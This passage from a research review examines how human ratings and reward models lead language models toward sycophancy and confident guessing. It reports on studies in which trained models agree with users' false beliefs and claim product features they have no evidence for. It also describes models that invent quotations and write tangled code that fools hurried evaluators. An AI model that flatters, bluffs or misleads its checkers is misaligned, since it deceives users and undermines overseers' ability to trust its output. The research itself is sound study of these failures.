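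The team graded samples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between two replies, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four replies, which the team split into pairs. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

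| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap in points, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

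Ties in agreeableness were the most common outcome in all three datasets, which makes the preference for agreeable replies look smaller than it is. In Community Alignment, the chosen reply was the single most agreeable of the four only 5.3% of the time. When the two replies differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

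Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. If raters liked agreement in general, they should prefer it across many kinds of claims, and the best evidence would come from claims that are wrong or unsupported. The average preference for agreement is weak, and many of the gaps in favor of agreement occur on claims where agreement is appropriate. The datasets differ on claims where it is inappropriate. Preferred replies were only slightly more likely to contain inappropriate agreement in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and there was almost no difference in Community Alignment.

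This is a good argument against the idea that raters prefer flattery in general, but a weaker one against the idea that they prefer it in some contexts. The largest gap in the table is on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where a critic of human feedback would expect it. The paper reports subsets with more than 100 comparisons, and a subset near that minimum would have a standard error of roughly 5 to 8 points. Even with that much error, the +23.4 would stand out, but the true value behind the −2.3 could easily be zero.

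A reward model can also learn to favor agreement when raters make no mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if a dataset contains many valid claims, raters may be right to prefer replies that validate them, yet a model trained on those ratings may learn a broader association between agreement and reward. For example, a reward model that cannot determine whether a user is right about tax law may still detect that a reply endorses the user's view, and such replies were usually preferred in its training data.

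### How the annotation protocol changes the answer

Differences in how the choices were collected probably explain much of the contrast between datasets. Chatbot Arena voters are real users who pick the reply they like. Crowd workers for HH-RLHF were asked to choose as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values, so its annotators may have judged the replies with more detachment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a measured preference depends on who is asked, what examples they see and what judgement they have to make, as well as on the replies.

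The stakes of the user's claim also affected the gap differently in each dataset. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed near zero in Community Alignment. This may be because crowd workers playing the role of a user become more careful when a mistake would be serious, while people with real problems want support, but the study did not test this explanation.

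Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement more when they judge replies to their own questions. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own questions, and their gap on invalid moral claims is by far the largest, which fits the conjecture. The overall figures fit it poorly, since HH-RLHF has the slightly larger gap. The datasets also differ in topics, raters and the models that wrote the replies, so the comparison is at most suggestive.

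There is more direct evidence that people like flattery about their own affairs. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,405 participants, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Participants still trusted and preferred these models. A developer would be unlikely to detect the harm from ratings supplied by such people.

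Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of annotators and suggest checking the gap for each type of claim and user before training. A developer could then reweight the data so that the pressure to agree does not fall mostly on claims that need correcting.

### Comfort and advice

Many requests for advice contain no claim to mark as true or false. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines whether replies protect the user's "face", a sociological term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. It defines social sycophancy as protecting face excessively, either by affirming the user or by not challenging them when the situation calls for it.

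The team took 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets and compared the preferred replies with the rejected ones. The preferred replies contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language, such as hedged suggestions. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, or to recommend ways of coping when the user could have changed the situation. The differences found were thus in how the replies were worded rather than in what they told the user to think or do.

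The published version, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the paper found significantly higher rates of social sycophancy in the preferred replies of four datasets, but the differences were small.

It is debatable how much of this is a fault. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that validation can comfort one user and mislead another. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that ELEPHANT counts warmth as sycophancy. To show this, it uses deliberately cold replies that minimize all three of the scores ELEPHANT gives to single replies. These replies passed ELEPHANT, but most failed the FIGS test of whether a reply offers validation where it is due. The advice data are therefore better evidence that raters like warmth than that they like to be misled.

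### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

Preference datasets mostly contain ordinary replies, few of which try hard to persuade anyone of something false. Training, however, pushes a model toward whatever scores highest. To test how raters and reward models judge persuasive falsehoods, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had a user state each one and ask for a comment.

They prepared three kinds of reply. The first was a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right." The second was a paragraph that explained the error. For the third, they took a version of Claude trained only for helpfulness, told it to deceive the reader subtly, sampled 4,096 paragraphs in support of the misconception, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

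The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic paragraph above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic paragraph higher 45% of the time. Misconceptions counted as harder if Claude 2 gave them a higher probability of being true. The hardest group includes the beliefs that the sun looks yellow from space and that all cells have a nucleus.

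Five crowd workers also compared each explained correction with its paired sycophantic paragraph, without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. None of them had stated the misconception, so the sycophantic paragraph did not flatter them. Their wrong choices look more like failures to spot a falsehood than a liking for agreement. The team suggests that combining several raters' votes, or helping the raters, might reduce such errors.

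The 95% figure may overstate the preference for sycophancy, since a reward model may simply prefer a full paragraph to a one-line objection. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, but one that still favors the sycophantic replies, because only they were selected from thousands of samples. It is best treated as a stress test, which is still relevant because optimizing against a reward model selects replies in the same way.

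In a follow-up, Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to select from 4,096 replies by a model they had told to deceive. Selection made the replies more truthful on average, since some samples refuted the misconception despite the instructions. On the hardest misconceptions, however, the selected reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. Selecting a truthful reply whenever one existed would have reduced this to about 25%. For roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful reply was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

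### What optimization does with a mixed reward

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour replies that agree with the user across a wide range of factual questions. In one type of prompt, the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In another, the user challenges an answer the assistant has already given. For each prompt, the team generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

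The agreeing replies had a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The exact share is somewhat uncertain. The team used different instructions to generate the two groups of replies, and one instruction asked the model to support the user, so the agreeing replies may also have been more encouraging in tone. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also do not fit the description. One printed in the paper asks for the assistant's favourite colour, with the user guessing blue, and one of the listed templates has the user suggest the correct answer. If the count included those prompts, some of the measured preference for agreement was harmless.

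The sign of the gap predicted whether best-of-N selection raised or lowered agreement. That result is more convincing than the exact share because the team measured the gap on one model's replies and ran the selection on a different model. Across all prompts, the second model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar mixture with the Claude 2 reward model. They used three measures of sycophancy:

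- Feedback: whether the assistant judges an argument more favourably when the user claims to like it.
- Answers: how far a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the assistant's answer.
- Mimicry: whether the assistant goes along with a user who attributes a poem to the wrong poet.

Choosing the best of up to 32 samples reduced mimicry and sycophancy in answers. But mimicry and sycophancy in feedback increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model. A different model, with 52 billion parameters, became more sycophantic in feedback and answers during its training, with no clear trend for mimicry.

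The team does not explain why mimicry fell under selection and rose under training, but notes that the outcome depends on the training prompts and other details. One plausible reason is that training on some prompts can change the network's replies to others, whereas selecting among replies leaves the network unchanged.

In a further comparison, the team placed a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant promises to give them. With this addition, the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic replies. This suggests that the model could already distinguish the more truthful reply in many of these cases, but that its ordinary scores gave truthfulness too little weight.

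These results are compatible with the small averages in the preference datasets, because optimization acts on the reward gap for each prompt (the covariance in the theory is also computed per prompt). Suppose agreement has a reward gap of +1 on a tenth of false-belief prompts and −0.1 on the rest. The average gap is then 0.01, which an audit of the whole dataset would probably miss. If the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time on all of these prompts, training at β = 2 raises agreement to 76% on that tenth and lowers it to 26% on the rest, so the overall rate rises only to 31%.

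At β = 10 the overall rate falls to 22%, even though the model agrees almost every time on the bad tenth. A developer who tracked only the average would see an improvement. The prompts in the bad tenth may not be a random selection. Judging by the Meta and Anthropic data, they may include moral disputes that personally involve the user and factual errors that few raters would catch.

### From preference data to a trained model

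A preference dataset alone does not determine how a model trained on it will behave. According to the theory, that behavior also depends on how often the model gave sycophantic replies before training and how strongly it was optimized, and the raters' choices show neither. The dataset also covers only replies that an earlier model wrote, whereas training can find replies that no rater has seen. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that they audited the labels in their preference data but did not train a model on them.

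Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the copies their developers had released after every stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered the score in four others and left it unchanged in one.

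The preference data did lean towards sycophancy. The team identified a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreement with a user's opinion from disagreement, and for all three models the preferred replies lay further towards agreement than the rejected ones. So a lean in the data did not reliably produce a more sycophantic model. The measure is rough, though, and may partly detect tone, since the texts that scored highest on it tended to contain cheerful words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun".

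Some results suggest that raters are not the only cause of sycophancy. OLMo 3's largest increase on questions of opinion, 11.7 points, came in the final stage of training, where automatic checks rather than preferences supplied the reward. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that earlier stages contribute. They added that if the reward model had strongly penalized sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it, but it remained.

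The results from the open models do not rule out a larger effect in commercial assistants. Two of the three models were trained on preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model on a fixed set of compared replies without a separate reward model. Unlike the reinforcement learning used to train InstructGPT and Claude 2, standard DPO does not sample new replies and search for ones that score well.

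Yang and colleagues also note that larger commercial models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote a sizeable part of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. Some of the sycophancy that appears to come from imitation may therefore have started with raters' choices about an earlier model, but the available records do not show how much.

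## Confident claims that raters cannot check

Users often ask assistants about things a rater cannot check in a few minutes, such as the career of a minor politician or the side effects of a rare drug. If the model has not learned the answer, its reply can be a guess or an admission of ignorance. A rater who cannot check the guess has to compare the two replies by how they read. The guess usually reads better, so training rewards confidence whether or not the claim is true.

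### When a guess earns more than "I don't know"

Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. The rater gives 1 point for an answer they can confirm, takes away 1 point for an error they catch, and gives nothing for "I don't know". A confident answer that they cannot check gets 0.6 points, because it sounds competent. If the rater can check a share c of such claims, a guess earns on average

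c · (0.2 · 1 − 0.8 · 1) + (1 − c) · 0.6 = 0.6 − 1.2c

With a rater who checks everything, a guess scores −0.6 and training favours "I don't know". The two replies tie when the rater can check half the claims, and the guess scores 0.3 when the rater can check a quarter. A harsher penalty can make training favour "I don't know" even if the rater checks only a quarter of the claims, as long as each caught error loses more than 2.5 points.

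The model's 20% chance of being right affects only the part of the formula for checked claims. When claims go unchecked, a guess that is right 2% of the time earns as much as a well-founded answer.

Averages across topics can hide this. Suppose the rater can check every claim about arithmetic and no claim about obscure people. A model that can tell the topics apart gets the highest ratings by admitting when it doesn't know an arithmetic answer and guessing when it doesn't know about a person. A developer who tested it only on questions with known answers might conclude that it was honest.

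The example assumes that raters overlook errors in confident text and score a confident answer above an admission of ignorance. The main tests of these assumptions date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now several generations old.

### How raters and reward models respond to confidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of replies with a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, as if the model did not know the topic. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 replies, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300. The table excludes refusals.

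| Hidden instruction | Replies with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Replies with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found errors least often in the authoritative replies, where the researchers found them most often. The researchers checked only about 60 replies per instruction, so their figures of 12.5% and 24.6% probably represent 6 and 14 faulty replies, which is too few to show that authoritative replies contain more errors. But the gap between the crowd workers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is too wide to be due to chance.

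The crowd workers' instructions told them to check facts using Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of replies, and few can have checked thoroughly at that rate. So the claims that raters cannot check in practice include many that they could check with more time or better pay.

A separate group of raters scored the replies for overall quality, and more assertive replies scored higher (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that good replies may simply sound more assured. In their earlier experiment with 900 replies, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. A disappointed rater may treat an honest "I don't know" as a refusal, although it is not quite one.

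Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for hedges such as "I think it's" in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure it's", were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Raters therefore slightly preferred plain statements to both hedges and expressions of certainty.

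A preference for plain statements still encourages overconfidence, because people read a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants hard questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI's answer. Participants chose to rely on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening contained a hedge, they looked up the answer instead about 90% of the time.

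The reward model's bias was much stronger than the raters'. The model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the gap between plain statements and hedges implies that raters would prefer the plain version more than 99% of the time, but the raters' actual preference was slight. However, the replies in this test were only openings such as "I think it's", so the exact scores may not apply to complete replies.

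*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on complete replies, adding either a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to each reply. The models consistently rated the version with the high score higher, even when the reply was the worse one of its original pair. Preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so the models cannot have learned this directly from raters. They probably generalized from a preference for assured wording, so a mild bias among raters can apparently become a strong one in the reward model.

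### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. In the best-known comparison, from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints this comparison.

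A loss of calibration does not show that raters reward confidence. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70%, and that answer is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores it one point above the alternatives, training at β = 2 raises its probability to about 95%, but it is still right only 70% of the time. Any reward that favours the likelier answer has this effect, including a reward from a program that checks answers.

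Users never see these probabilities, only the confidence a model expresses in words. Leng and colleagues asked models to answer questions and then state a confidence score. The scores varied widely before reinforcement learning and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards. When the researchers ran their own training on two model families, accuracy generally rose but calibration got worse.

They also tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on replies that raters chose and low stated confidence on replies that raters rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

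adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the reply without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A reply stated with zero confidence earns exactly the average, while full confidence doubles the reply's distance from the average. Full confidence therefore increases the reward if the reply scores above average and reduces it if the reply scores below.

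Both corrections improved calibration and either maintained accuracy or raised it. Using the retrained reward model lowered one 8-billion-parameter model's calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. But each method relies on raters or on the reward model to decide which answers are good. A model trained this way learns to be confident when its answer will win approval, and when nobody can check a claim, approval may have little to do with whether the claim is true.

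### Ratings before and after the consequences

*RLHS*, by Kaiqu Liang and co-authors, runs a more direct test by letting the rater find out the truth. In a simulated online shop, a customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot has a list of eight features for each product, some of them marked as not specified, and the customer cannot see this list. The customer scores 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

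The team trained small open models as shop assistants using either immediate or hindsight feedback. With immediate feedback, the rater compared two chatbots right after the conversations. With hindsight feedback, the rater first learned whether the purchased product met the requirement. A larger language model played both the customer and the rater and provided 10,000 training comparisons. The team used both PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and DPO. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B.

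| Feedback and algorithm | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True value to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Immediate, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average value of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked what they needed. They would have been better off buying nothing, yet their satisfaction was almost perfect.

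Immediate feedback did more damage with PPO than with DPO, which does not search for new high-scoring replies. This may help explain why preference training, which mostly used DPO, changed sycophancy so little in the open models Yang and colleagues studied.

The team then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B, both trained with DPO. Straight after the conversation, when chat raters normally give their verdict, participants rated the two assistants about equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the one trained with hindsight. Once participants knew what they had bought, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first assistant and 23% with the second.

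All the approval used in training came from a language model, and people took part only in the evaluation. To check that model, the team asked 30 people to choose between two shops in each of ten scenarios. The majority agreed with the model every time, but ten scenarios is a small sample. The shop is also an extreme case, because a rater giving immediate feedback can check none of the chatbot's claims about features, which corresponds to c = 0 in the example above.

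Hindsight also helps only with what the rater eventually finds out. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although its list included a suitable one for $770. The customer bought the $950 dishwasher, which met the requirement, and never learned about the cheaper one.

Hindsight feedback also breaks MONA's rule that approval must not depend on an action's results, even though the outcomes in *RLHS* are only simulated.

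### What the shop assistants learned to claim

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what the assistants trained on immediate feedback told their customers. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. The team made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the chatbot's list showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or did not specify. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

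| What the chatbot's list showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the list did not specify the feature, the share of replies that gave no definite answer about it fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. Llama 2 7B changed similarly.

Liang and colleagues stress that false claims increased more when the truth was unknown than when the assistant had evidence against the claim. The difference is statistically significant but not large. The odds of a positive claim rose about 21-fold when the truth was unknown and 16-fold when the assistant had contrary evidence. Similar increases make sense, because a rater who cannot see the list cannot tell whether the assistant is guessing or lying.

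To test for indifference, the team asked each model a multiple-choice question about the feature and took the probability of its answer as its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An honest model and a consistent liar both score near 0 on the index, because their claims depend on what they believe. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores near 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The team concludes that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, not confused about it.

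That reading is plausible, but the index may exaggerate the change, because a correlation tends to be weak when nearly all the claims are positive. A model that claimed a feature whenever it thought the feature was at least 10% likely would be overclaiming, but its claims would still depend on its beliefs. It could get a high score on the index without being indifferent to the truth.

The team also had a language model label misleading rhetoric. In the shop, true but misleading statements rose by 57.8% and unsupported claims by 55.6%. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios outside the shop, the increases were only about 8 to 10%. These labels are weaker evidence than the table because people who labelled the same texts barely agreed, although the model usually matched the majority. The team reused the trained models and the shop from *RLHS*, so the study explains the earlier result in more detail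 but does not independently confirm it.

### Guessing without a human rater

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, offer an explanation of guessing that doesn't depend on human raters. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because no pattern links people to their birthdays. Later training could teach the model to say it doesn't know, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know".

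A review of ten popular benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who tune models to do well on such benchmarks are therefore tuning them to guess.

In terms of the worked example, this grader checks every claim but takes away no points for errors, so the guess earns 0.2 instead of −0.6. Complete checking does not stop guessing unless a wrong answer also costs more than an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

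p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9 points.

The two explanations predict different behaviour. Accuracy-only grading rewards the answer most likely to be right, so a model has no reason to claim something it has good evidence against. It does have a reason when it is trained for approval from raters who cannot check its claims, which fits the shop assistants that learned to claim features that their own list showed were missing.

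Accuracy-only grading, however, can explain guessing in models that learn from automatic checks. Since such checks are now common, this grading may account for more of the guessing in current models than raters do. Kalai and colleagues make a theoretical argument and do not measure how much of any model's guessing comes from how developers grade it. They also cite evidence that RLHF reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, many of which raters can probably recognize.

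The two causes can also combine, because several of the benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and such a grader has some of the same weakness as a hurried rater. Kalai and colleagues note that these graders may sometimes accept a wrong answer that is a bluff.

### How often leading models guess in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis that scores wrong answers below admissions of ignorance. Models answer factual questions from a range of industries and academic fields without searching. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

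Recent rates reported by Artificial Analysis range from 4% to 59%. In "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026), it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

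A leading model has a hallucination rate of 4%, so guessing is not an unavoidable result of how developers build language models. A low rate doesn't require more knowledge either. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and both answered 38.8% of its questions correctly. Llama gave wrong answers to 30% of all the questions and Gemma to 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more often. By Artificial Analysis's definition, their hallucination rates would be about 49% and 96%.

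A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate is not always a good sign. On *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which the paper describes as a serious limit on their usefulness.

The spread does not show why some models guess more than others, because the models come from different companies and differ in their training text, raters, reward models and automatic rewards. A rate of 59% could come from raters who dislike hedging, from automatic grading that gives no credit for "I don't know", or from a decision to give users an answer whenever possible. A rate of 4% could mean that a developer improved its raters or added a penalty for wrong answers. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train copies of one starting model, change only the raters or only the penalty,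 and give every copy the same test.

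## Experiments with evaluators who have little time

Unlike the customers in the simulated shop, many raters have the evidence in front of them, in a long document or a program they can run, but only a few minutes to check a reply against it. In the best-known experiment under these conditions, by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. Another team has since examined the code and argues that faults in the training set-up may have caused much of the effect.

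### The tasks, the rewards and the judges

For reading comprehension, Wen's team used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The team kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. For programming, the team used APPS, a collection of difficult problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

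The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. After a first stage of imitating examples, the team trained them with PPO on one of three rewards:

- Task-specific reward (questions): a reward model that predicts whether people would accept an answer and its argument. Its 8,525 training examples came from an earlier experiment on debate by Khan and colleagues, whose judges had no time limit.
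- General reward (questions): a reward model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.
- Two-test reward (programs): 1 point if the program passes the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 if it does not.

The two-test reward imitates a hurried programmer. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple. The reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49.

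People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had 3 minutes per answer and could see the passage. For the programs, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had 10 minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for a correct verdict than for a wrong one. The team had also dropped 20 of the 65 people it first hired, for reasons such as carelessness or blind agreement with the model, so these judges were probably more careful than typical crowd workers.

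### Approval without correctness

The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two rates cover the same problems.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs, two-test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
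| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up less accurate than chance. Approval rose by 6.0 points and the error rate by 15.6, so the judges must have accepted fewer right answers as well as more wrong ones. If they had only become more lenient, the error rate could not have risen more than approval, because accepting another wrong answer raises both equally and accepting another right answer lowers the error rate. If about half of the answers were right, the judges' approval of right answers fell by roughly 10 points.

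The samples are modest, with about 100 problems for each false positive rate and only ten people for the result on programs. Nine of them made more errors after the training, but the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The evidence is stronger for the questions, where 71% and 76% of judges got worse under the two rewards (p = 0.003 for both).

The judges also became more confident in their wrong judgments. For the questions, more of them accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence. For the programs, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers know that difficult code often contains a hidden bug.

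### How the outputs misled people

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the starting model's was often irrelevant or nonsensical. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals. The trained model picked the wrong option and supported it with what looked like quotations from economic studies, full of dollar figures. The judge agreed and wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

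The trained model also argued more consistently. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, it defended one option throughout, and its mistakes were subtler, such as a false causal claim.

Wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before training, they typically failed the first test a judge wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of the judge's tests. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges who could not follow the code had to rely on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure made the error easier to find and the program easier to reject.

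### Effort, and a control trained on correctness

The timing data do not suggest that the judges put less effort into checking the trained models' outputs. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. For the questions, they used the full three minutes both before and after training, so those times are little evidence of effort, except that the judges had no time to spare.

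In a more informative check, Wen and colleagues changed the reward to true correctness, trained further models on it, and had people judge 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had under the other rewards. On the questions, the models' arguments were often unconvincing because training did not reward good arguments, and many judges marked themselves as unsure. On the programs, judges became more confident and better calibrated.

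The control makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning produces this effect with every reward. It cannot show which feature of the other rewards caused the effect, and this became the main point of dispute.

### What the reward models could not see

The dispute began when Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the experiment. They published their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in 2026 as a blog post at ICLR, the machine learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier. They reproduced the main training result, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, but their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model answered "B" to 88.5% of questions.

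They found two problems in the code that the original paper does not mention. The first is that neither reward model received the passage during reinforcement learning. Both scored an answer from the question, the two options and the model's argument, and the task-specific reward model had also learned from examples without passages. The judges in the debate experiment that supplied those examples did not have the whole story either, but they could see which quotations a program had matched to the text.

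The covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues predicts the effect of training on such a reward. Suppose half of the answers are right, and 30% of the arguments are polished, whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose also that a reward model without access to the passage gives polished arguments 1 point and clumsy ones 0. At β = 2, training raises the share of polished arguments to 76% but leaves the share of wrong answers at 50%, because the score is unrelated to correctness. Approval would then rise without any gain in correctness, as Wen's team observed. A real reward model could still use common sense to guess which option is likelier, so its scores would not be entirely unrelated to correctness.

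The second problem is that the model in training received only 482 tokens of each passage, less than a tenth of the average length, because the code cut the rest. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to determine the right answer, and it judged the text insufficient for about 86–88% of examples. GPT-4o can make mistakes in judging this, but it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full passage.

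This changes how one should interpret the invented evidence, because a model that has seen only the opening of a story cannot quote the relevant part and has to guess an answer and make up the evidence for it. The reward model could not penalize it for doing so. In ordinary RLHF, developers normally try to give both models the document in question.

This also makes the control trained on correctness seem less decisive. The experiment compared a reward based on the true answer with rewards from models that lacked the evidence. For the questions, it did not include a reward from an approver who has the evidence but sometimes misjudges it, which would be closer to most RLHF.

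### The rerun with the full passage

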